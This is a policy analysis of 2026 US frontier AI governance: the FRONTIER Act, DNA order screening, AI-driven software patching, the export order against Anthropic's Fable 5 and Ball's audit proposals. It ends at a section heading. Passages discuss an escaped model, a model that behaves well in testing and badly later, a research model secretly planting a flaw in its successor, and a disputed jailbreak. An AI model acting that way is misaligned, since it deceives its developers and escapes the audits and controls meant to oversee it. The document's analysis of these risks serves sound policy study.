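Such a company would also stay out of the middle tier, because it would not have $50 million in revenue. It would need no safety framework, audit, IVO or registration. If it released nothing, it would not have to publish reports on its models either. It would have to report critical safety incidents, and the Secretary could suspend its models, but no outsider would be responsible for looking for grounds to suspend them. Ball's 2025 draft avoided this mistake by counting only spending. King would let either test bring a company into the top tier, and the same one-word change would work for the middle tier.

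The computing threshold is harder to repair. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training, which the bill also counts. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, might still be above the threshold.

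If they are, Anthropic would remain a frontier developer, but many of the bill's duties apply only to frontier models. The company could release a Claude model below the line without the required report, even if the model was the best in the world at something dangerous. If the model escaped, Anthropic would not have to tell the Commerce Department, and the Secretary could not use the emergency power to suspend it. A rival that had never trained a model above the line would have no duties under the bill.

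The problem will probably get worse, because the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years with 10^26, the threshold. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider more efficient training methods, which makes little sense if the threshold can only go up.

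A different measure of training might not work much better. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pacing AI development by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before further training. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan replied that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored only 137. A limit based on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

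King would let the Under Secretary raise or lower the computing threshold and add tests of dangerous abilities, so that a model with a high enough score would also count as a frontier model. Testing is a better approach because it measures what people are worried about. But a computing threshold lets a company know before training whether the law will apply. With a test, it may find out only once the model exists, when staff may already be using it.

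### State laws and the wait for federal ones

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits of how they handle that risk, or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI, and apply their general laws. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

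California's SB 813 would probably survive, since it does not require any developer to hire an IVO. A state power to shut down a dangerous model, which Newsom's November recommendations included, might also survive, because shutdowns are not one of the three areas. Congress may not have intended to override a state's reporting rules while leaving the state free to shut down a model.

The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years, but this narrower version has no end date. ARI also objects that it would begin immediately, although the federal system would take much longer to set up. Developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire compliance auditors. IVO assessments would take longer still, because the Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers then have up to a year from the first suitable licence. If the clause cancelled existing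 state laws at once, the country might have no law requiring a safety framework for the first year. The word "new" could be read to mean that older laws would continue, but the sponsors' summary suggests otherwise. Congress could prevent this gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

Even that timetable may be optimistic. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the bill creates the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions. The bill authorises no money for the office and no special pay for technical experts, though the June draft gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation both. The office could charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registration. As written, the bill strengthens Ball's doubts about funding and Weil's about who would oversee the certifiers.

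### Is it still light-touch?

Samuel Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praised the bill as "light-touch with dynamic, third-party oversight where the risks are greatest" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. King likes that the bill leaves technical standards out of the statute, so verifiers can change their methods as AI changes. Anton Leicht, who had feared that private governance would drain expertise from government, called it a good bill and thought federal third-party evaluation could build capacity quickly. Bullock called it the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced anywhere.

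Free-market groups had been less friendly to the June draft. The Washington Examiner reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, and NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, considered the draft's auditing too aggressive. The July bill keeps compulsory audits but reserves the most intensive ones for fewer companies. Stout's criticism that Ball's scheme mostly reorganises state oversight applies more strongly to the bill, because the largest developers could not opt out.

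Most of the bill still meets the usual test for a light-touch measure, since developers would not need permission to train or release a model. A developer could release a model before its IVO reports, or even after an unfavorable report. Large developers would have to register before working on frontier models, but the bill does not explicitly let officials reject a complete filing.

The emergency power does not meet that test, because the Secretary could stop a model before it had hurt anyone. It still differs considerably from licensing, which requires the company to show that its model is safe. Here the government has to show that the model is dangerous, and must do so again every 90 days. Thierer accepts the power to recall dangerous products, but recalls usually apply to products already on sale, and this power would also cover models still in training.

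The effect of emergency orders would depend largely on how the Secretary used them. If officials signaled that anyone who released a model against an IVO's advice could expect an order, developers would start waiting for the IVO's approval. The requirement that the danger be imminent should make such a threat hard to carry out, but a developer might not want to risk 45 days without access to a court.

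## Defences against particular threats: DNA order screening and software patching

Disclosure laws, audits and whistleblower protections are meant to make AI developers more careful. Other measures place few demands on developers and instead protect what an attacker would target. A DNA supplier that screens its orders can stop a would-be bioterrorist whether his instructions came from an American model, a Chinese model or a library book. Patching a company's software makes it harder for any attacker to break in. Optimists tend to support these measures even when they disagree about disclosure or certification.

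### The steps outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for these defences in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that developers can ever train a model to refuse every harmful request, because the harm usually depends on facts the model does not have. They write that making a model nobody can misuse is "like trying to make a computer that cannot be used for bad things". An attacker targeting a company might ask a model to summarise public social media posts, and then to write a friendly email to an employee. Each task is innocent by itself, and only the attacker's own program connects them. A model that refused all such tasks would be useless to honest customers.

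After a model has written a phishing email, the email still has to get past a spam filter. The employee who receives it has to click on a link to a fake website, which her browser may block, and the attacker then has to get around the security of her computer. Narayanan and Kapoor call these defences "downstream" of the model. Engineers spent decades building them against human attackers, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the same defences, if strengthened, will work against attackers who use AI.

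Optimist commentators apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Information about such weapons was online before chatbots existed, and a terrorist with good instructions would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Controls on the materials and equipment work equally well whether or not the terrorist has used AI.

These defences also work against a fraudster who has switched to an open-weight model to avoid a developer's monitoring.

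Narayanan and Kapoor call their overall strategy resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb a shock and limit the damage. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on open-weight models. Their main objection is that a country relying on nonproliferation has no other defences ready if someone steals a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one.

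They support some rules for developers, including transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which they think would help however AI turns out. But they would put most of the effort into resilience, and they regard licensing as a mistake.

### Does the argument need AI to be "normal"?

The essay is best known for predicting that AI will take decades to transform the economy because businesses adopt new technology slowly. That prediction does not help much with misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged this on May 21, 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. A criminal does not have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator before using a new model. The risk depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the model.

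Optimist commentators expect AI that finds software flaws to help defenders more than attackers, and they cite the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. Defenders got more out of them than attackers did, because defenders can see their own code and are allowed to change it.

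Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that when worms first spread across the internet, attackers overwhelmed defenders for a while, and teenagers knocked major websites offline. They think AI could upset the balance again, putting schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk.

Even so, they set a high bar for what they call extraordinary intervention. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. When the danger is misuse, the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would be extraordinary in the first two ways but not the third, because Congress would have enacted it. They are comfortable with voluntary testing before release, since it could give defenders time to prepare.

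Some critics reject the premise that AI is normal technology but still support the policy. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post, argues that because AI is abnormal, it is even more important not to slow down defensive uses while adversaries speed up their attacks. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo now works with, disputes six claims in *AI as Normal Technology*, including that advanced AI will spread slowly. If the group is right and capabilities jump profoundly within two to ten years, defenders will have far less time than they had with fuzzers.

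### An unusually broad letter

Some other optimists share Ball's preference for such defences over general rules for AI models. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter that his think tank helped organise in June, asked Congress to make suppliers of synthetic DNA check their orders. Ball and Kapoor signed it, as did the economist Alex Tabarrok of the Mercatus Center, Alec Stapp of the Institute for Progress, and Jason Crawford of the Roots of Progress Institute.

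The signers conceded that the evidence on how AI affects biological threats today is mixed. They argued that screening is worth having whatever one thinks of AI, because scientists and governments have recognised the danger for decades.

The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed too. They were asking Congress to regulate another industry, which is easier than accepting rules for their own. But the heads of two DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed.

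### Who checks a DNA order

Laboratories can order custom-made DNA online by sending a supplier the sequence they need. Before shipping an order, the supplier can use software to compare it with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and have staff verify the customer's identity and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. If something looks wrong, the supplier can ask questions, refuse the order or report it.

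DNA order screening began voluntarily. In 2002, scientists made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA, which showed that the technology could be misused. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that private groups then started work on preventing misuse, and that suppliers had screening software by the mid-2000s. Several suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to agree on safeguards.

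When screening is voluntary, a supplier that skips it can charge less than a responsible competitor, because screening costs a modest amount of money (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025).

About 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, according to expert estimates in ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). Screening could miss more than 20% of terrorists, because they have good reason to look for a careless supplier. The estimate also doesn't measure how well the other suppliers screen, which nobody has had the job of checking.

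### From the Action Plan to the November policy

The federal government first used research funding to promote DNA order screening. The Biden administration's framework of April 2024, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, required scientists with federal life sciences grants to buy from suppliers that screened orders. Suppliers mostly attested to their own screening. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, and that July his AI Action Plan, which Ball helped draft, called for enforcement in place of voluntary attestation.

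The replacement appeared on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it will work when it is fully in force in October 2027:

- Scientists with federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers.
- The suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
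- The institute writes the standards, maintains the list of dangerous sequences, and tests both the software and the suppliers.
- New benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and become ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, also applies.

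The government certifies the suppliers, tests their software and requires machines to block unapproved work, which is much stricter than anything Ball or Kapoor would accept for AI. The difference can be defended because experts can list the sequences that worry them, however imperfectly, and most biologists never order one. Nobody can write a comparable list of dangerous requests to a general-purpose model, because so many harmless requests could form part of a crime.

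Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting by the journal Science. But he was unsure the institute would have the money to do so much work so quickly. The policy makes the institute's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the many benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to take these back but does not require it.

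The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover private buyers. A supplier that sells to both universities and private companies may screen all its customers, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also rewrite the policy.

Only Congress can fix either problem. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, which would require suppliers to screen all orders and customers, and a similar California bill. NTI wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, and have the Commerce Department issue binding rules within a year of enactment. The House bill dates only from August 31, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it in committee, but NTI is already aiming for the next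 Congress.

An American law would not bind a foreign supplier that sells only to foreigners. But Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers, and notes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

### AI-designed proteins and the repaired software

Screening software flags DNA sequences that resemble known dangerous ones. AI protein design tools can produce sequences that look quite different but may do the same thing. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports a test by a team led by Microsoft researchers of whether the software detects such sequences.

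heise online's *Study* reports that researchers used open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems. Thousands of the variants went undetected. The researchers worked entirely on computers and did not make any of the proteins.

The team then worked with the companies to update the software and its databases. In a second trial, the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec. The first trial counted misses among all the variants, so the two results do not show exactly how much the software improved. It is also unclear how many of the designs would have worked as real proteins.

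The study supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one important way. The protein design software was open-source, so by the time anyone knew about the problem, its developer could not have recalled every copy, even if a rule had required it. The screening companies could still repair their own tools, and the repair protects against anyone who uses similar software.

But the repair happened because the researchers volunteered to look and the companies cooperated. IDT, a DNA manufacturer, says the study recommends continuous testing and quotes its call for governments to fund regular assessments. The November policy would make federal testing routine if Congress funds it.

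In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, an outside scientist pointed to the harder task of predicting whether an entirely new protein would be dangerous, which a list of known threats cannot show.

People who work on screening are now less sure of it than the letter in June might suggest. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit, wants more than 80% of DNA companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. In November, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless companies update them. Alexanian, who also worked on the Science study, had just taken charge of Sentinel's DNA programme. The three remain optimistic, but say screening could become "less robust than we previously hoped", in which case they would shift their effort elsewhere. They could not find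 anyone working full-time on securing benchtop machines.

Gronvall would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness. Unlike screening, these help even if the virus comes from nature or from a supplier nobody checked.

### Software that finds its own flaws

The second defence, software patching, uses AI directly. Attackers get into computers through flaws in software, so a model that is good at finding flaws can help either attackers or defenders, depending on who uses it first.

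DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested the defensive use of AI in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems to find and repair flaws in large programs without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. The average task cost about $152.

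Within a year, Anthropic's Mythos model had far exceeded those results. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noted that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

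Anthropic published the first results on May 22 in an update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

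These partners were mostly large companies repairing their own products. Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Repairs to these projects fell far behind.

| Stage, by May 22, 2026 | Flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
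| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers, some without a prior check | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the Mythos findings that people checked were real flaws. But maintainers had repaired only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If the unchecked findings are real at the same rate, Mythos had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in these projects, and maintainers had patched about 2% of them.

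Anthropic gives fair reasons for the low figure. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and much of that time remained. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic also describes "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they couldn't keep up.

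Companies fixed their own code faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Paid staff who control the code can evidently keep pace with AI much better than volunteers can. Anthropic sells the tool these customers used, so it has an interest in reporting such numbers, but the contrast is plausible.

A patch also protects nobody until people install it. Once it is released, attackers can study it to find the flaw in the old version, so a hospital that waits six months to update may be in more danger than it was before the release. Better models shorten the time attackers need to do this, but the hospital still has to wait for its overworked technicians to install the update.

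### A head start that one company chose to give

Project Glasswing only partly fits the resilience argument. The repairs work against any attacker, but the defenders had time to make them because Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else. Withholding it for a few months was voluntary nonproliferation, as no law in force that April required it.

Anthropic wrote in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos, and that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing one. If a less cautious developer had built such a model first, software would have had just as many flaws, but attackers and defenders would have started looking for them on the same day.

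Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing "important but insufficient". They accept that restricting access can help in the short run but point out that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. By July, the Chinese company 360 Security Technology claimed to have matching tools, the newsletter Resilient Cyber reported. If the claim was true, Glasswing's partners had a head start of about three months, roughly one standard disclosure period. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, adds that existing models can already help attackers.

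Access was also uneven. On June 2, Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Two hundred well-chosen organisations can protect a great many people, because billions of devices run their code. But the small hospitals and town governments that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about still depend on others to find the flaws in their systems and on their own staff to install the fixes.

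Defenders can also lose access to AI models. A federal order briefly shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 that summer. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, argued that the shutdown slowed defenders more than attackers, who had already built capable systems from several other models.

Early access may still be a good idea, but a country that wants defenders to have a head start should probably decide how long it lasts and who gets it, rather than hope that the leading developer is careful. Ball and Thierer would have reason to dislike such a rule because it would delay some releases, though Kapoor and Narayanan might accept a brief delay that gave defenders time.

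### Who pays, and who has to act

Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience partly because it imposes no costs on AI companies. The burden falls instead on the DNA suppliers who pay for screening, the volunteers who repair software in their spare time, and the taxpayers who fund the testing. Ball's complaint about leaving government to deal with AI fraud alone applies here too. Kapoor and Narayanan do suggest taxing AI companies, but to support journalism and the arts.

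They say governments have neglected resilience because it requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, several agencies to cooperate, and thousands of local bodies to follow through, while the president can restrict an AI company with a single order. They warned in May that a government that fails to invest in resilience will end up taking harsher and less effective action against the companies, and the order against Fable 5 came within weeks.

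DNA screening has a rule with penalties, though it covers only part of the market. Software patching has no similar rule, and a maintainer or hospital that ignores a warning about a flaw usually breaks no law. A general duty to patch would be hard to impose on unpaid volunteers, so funding would probably work better for them, but a large company that sells the software could bear a legal duty. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* asks the executive branch to work with companies to decide which flaws to repair first, and urges businesses to strengthen their defences within months.

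Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research centre, argues that there is a limit to how long defenders can stay ahead through skill with software alone. It compares their contest with attackers to a treadmill that AI has sped up. Narayanan was more hopeful about catastrophic risks in general, saying in a World Bank presentation on *AI as Normal Technology*, "We have work to do but we're on track." Defenders were closer to being on track in finding software flaws than in fixing them.

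### Dangers with no outside step

An attacker has to obtain materials to release a virus, or get into a power station's computers to shut it down. DNA order screening and software patching can block those steps. When a chatbot encourages a troubled teenager to hurt himself, as the Raine family alleges one did, the harm happens inside the conversation, so neither defence applies. His parents or his school may notice in time, but only the company that runs the chatbot can change how it answers.

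Outside defences are equally useless against someone who already controls them. A government that uses AI to watch its own citizens does not have to break into the cameras and databases, because it owns them. This kind of danger is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for wanting powerful AI in many hands.

The hardest case is a model that acts against its developer's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, much as they do for misuse, that the main defences lie downstream of the model. They are partly right, because an escaped model trying to rob a bank would face the same patched software as a human thief, and one trying to order dangerous DNA would face the same screening as a human buyer. The AI agents that attacked outside systems in 2026 had to find a way in, and better security would have made that harder.

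Patching software does not stop a model that has already been given the passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations will not give a system that much access until it has proved reliable in less important work. If a robot robbed a shop because its owner wanted paperclips quickly, for example, the owner would not send it on another errand. Such trials would expose a model that is merely clumsy, but not one that behaves well during testing and badly later.

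They regard such deception as an important engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it lying. That may turn out to be right, but it is no longer a downstream defence, because it depends on the developer doing the work properly, which disclosure rules and audits are supposed to check.

More fundamentally, they don't build policy around this danger because they consider it speculative. They compare it with asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled whether the asteroid was on course to hit, and they think research could likewise show whether catastrophic misalignment is a real possibility. The comparison is less reassuring than they intend, because astronomers could observe the asteroid through their own telescopes, while much of the evidence about frontier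 models is inside the companies that build them.

A model used for AI research would not have to buy anything, break into another system or send anything outside the company to secretly introduce a flaw into its successor. A DNA supplier or a bank's security team would therefore have nothing to check, though the developer or an auditor with access to the developer's internal models might notice the flaw.

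## Federal action in 2026: an export order, Ball's reform list and the Joint Commitment

Only a developer, or an outsider with access to its internal models, could notice a flaw of that kind. The federal government acted in 2026 without a law written to give it such access or to define when it could stop a dangerous model. In June, it set up a voluntary testing programme and then used export law to restrict two Anthropic models. Ball then published a list of what he thought the country should do instead. In September, six companies signed a pledge at the White House.

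### Voluntary testing

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. Under the order, developers of the most capable models could choose to let the government review them up to 30 days before release. The order also required the National Security Agency to write classified tests of how well models can hack, and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes the order's goals as promoting innovation and reducing burdensome regulation.

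PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls the new order a full circle. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's AI order, which had placed mandatory requirements on developers.

The White House had planned to sign the new order on May 21, but cancelled the ceremony after David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, reportedly warned the president that voluntary review might not stay voluntary. Ball, who had a similar worry, argued when Trump signed the order that it would work as a licensing regime in practice. The programme remained formally optional. By early August, according to the blogger Alex Goryachev, the White House had finalised the terms with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and testing was still voluntary.

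### The order against Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models.

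Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that week. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that anyone could use Fable 5, but only Project Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5. Because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) set out both sides' accounts.

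Sacks, who now defended the order, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

Anthropic said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor, known flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the American and British governments and several outside groups to test the safeguards for thousands of hours. None of the testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic conceded that someone probably would find one eventually, and that no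 developer could yet make a model immune to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release any model.

That last argument is persuasive if the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic described. The government never published evidence that it was worse, but Anthropic had an interest in calling it minor. A fairly simple test could have narrowed the disagreement by comparing how much the jailbroken Fable 5 and models already on sale each helped an attacker.

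### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule usually requires. The department had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called their use against AI models unprecedented.

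If a company in Ohio gives controlled technology to a visiting foreign engineer, export law may treat this as an export to the engineer's home country. This rule is a fairly good fit for foreign Anthropic employees who handle model weights, but a poor fit for a customer who types a question and reads the answer, because she never sees the weights or the code.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the letter after Bloomberg published it on June 16. Commerce has previously said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet its restrictions applied equally to a student in Canada and a Russian officer.

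Commerce could answer that access to a model gradually gives the technology away, because a rival can send the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this, which is called distillation. But people can also reconstruct a program's source code, with difficulty, from the compiled version, and the export rules don't treat sharing the compiled version with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

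Rozenshtein suggested a different theory, that some answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. This could justify blocking those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would need to show that Anthropic's filters were failing. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, because export controls had not traditionally covered it.

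Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, thought the legal authority was plausible. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter, called that authority "novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on June 23. Commerce began to let specific trusted partners use the models again, and it ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). The restriction had lasted 18 days, which gave the courts little time to decide whether it was legal.

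### Ball's list of June 26

Ball published his response, *What Should Be Done*, on Hyperdimensional while Fable 5 was still unavailable. He wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also appeared to be limited to a small set of American companies at the government's request. He was ten days from starting work at OpenAI, which stood to gain from clearer rules. He presented the proposals as his own.

He agreed with the administration that frontier models posed serious dangers. He blamed officials and outside allies who had played down those dangers, and recalled a leaked draft order from seven months earlier that called catastrophic risk a "purely speculative suspicion". He also doubted that the government could quickly write a good safety standard. Officials had fired the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within days of hiring him, and the rest of the staff had reportedly been told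 to stop work for much of the crisis.

His plan for the next six to 18 months had these main parts:

- Congress would turn the California, New York and Illinois laws on safety frameworks into federal law.
- Private experts would audit the largest developers, to check that they followed their frameworks and that they properly controlled AI systems used to build better AI.
- Government would license the auditors. There could be several, for instance one for cyberattacks, one for biological threats and one for AI that improves AI.
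- Certified companies would get a reward, such as protection from some lawsuits or the right to sell models to the government. Alternatively, certification could be compulsory for the largest developers.
- Government would put its own effort into patching critical software, screening DNA orders and watching for new diseases. Security agencies would keep testing models for threats they know best.

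Most of these measures came from Ball's earlier work, where he had usually proposed them separately.

| Part of the June list | Where Ball had proposed it | What he changed |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Draft federal bill, October 2025 | Outsiders would check that companies follow them |
| Licensed private auditors | *Framework*, April 2025 | Auditors start from the company's own framework instead of writing their own standards; a liability shield is optional |
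| Rules for the company, not for each model | Paper with Ketan Ramakrishnan, July 2025 | Applied to audits |
| DNA order screening | AI Action Plan, July 2025, which he helped draft | Paired with disease surveillance and software patching |

Ball's June plan combines his October bill with his April proposal, which repairs some of the weaknesses of each. The October bill would have produced safety plans that nobody outside the company had to check. The April proposal had auditors, but each would have had to invent a standard before auditing anyone. Under the June plan, the auditors start with the safety plan the company has already written.

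The company still writes that document itself, and Ball accepted this as a fair criticism. He replied that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the leading developers are best placed to try, and that there isn't much time. After a few years inside the companies, the auditors might agree on best practices. Either they or a government agency could then write a common standard.

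He preferred private auditors because government pay scales and purchasing rules would make it hard to hire top experts or get them enough computing power. He also thought the European Union might trust a private body's audits more than an American agency's, which could spare companies some duplicate regulation.

The idea of regulating companies comes from *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which argued that laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or their uses. In June, Ball added that if models keep learning while in use, an official who approved one version would know little about the next.

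The compulsory option departs furthest from Ball's earlier position. If a large developer could not "participate in the AI field" without a certificate, it would need permission to operate, even if no official had to approve each model. That would be a kind of licensing, so only the version with rewards is light-touch. Ball did not choose between the two, and the difference may be less clear in practice, because he expected regulated businesses to avoid uncertified developers and insurers to refuse to cover them.

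The list does not mention whistleblowers.

### Checking on AI that improves AI

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable systems, which then help build still more capable ones. *Radical Optionality* says that by April 2026, engineers at some frontier companies had reported that AI was writing most of the code for its successors. Ball wrote two posts on recursive self-improvement in February. In June, he pointed out that every frontier developer planned to devote much of its computing power to automated research, and asked how outsiders would know what was happening.

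A published framework won't be enough to answer that question for long. Suppose a company promises that a person will review every change an AI system makes to the software that trains its next model. If the system makes 1,000 changes a day, an annual audit would have to cover 365,000. The auditor could check a sample, but might discover the problem up to a year after reviewers stopped reading the changes. Ball therefore suggested continuous, AI-assisted audits, which could flag a missing review the same day.

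Nobody has built such a system for frontier developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar plan from OpenAI for relying on things that do not yet exist, including a supply of certified assessors and ways to measure self-improvement and loss of control. The institute expects these to take several years to build. Ball had anticipated this objection, saying that organisations that test frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, had been developing for years. They are a reasonable start, but a group that can test a finished model may still have no reliable way to tell whether a company's staff are losing control of its research.

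Ball called the draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan had published that month "very close" to his plan, but Congress had not passed any version of it by September.

### What six companies signed in September

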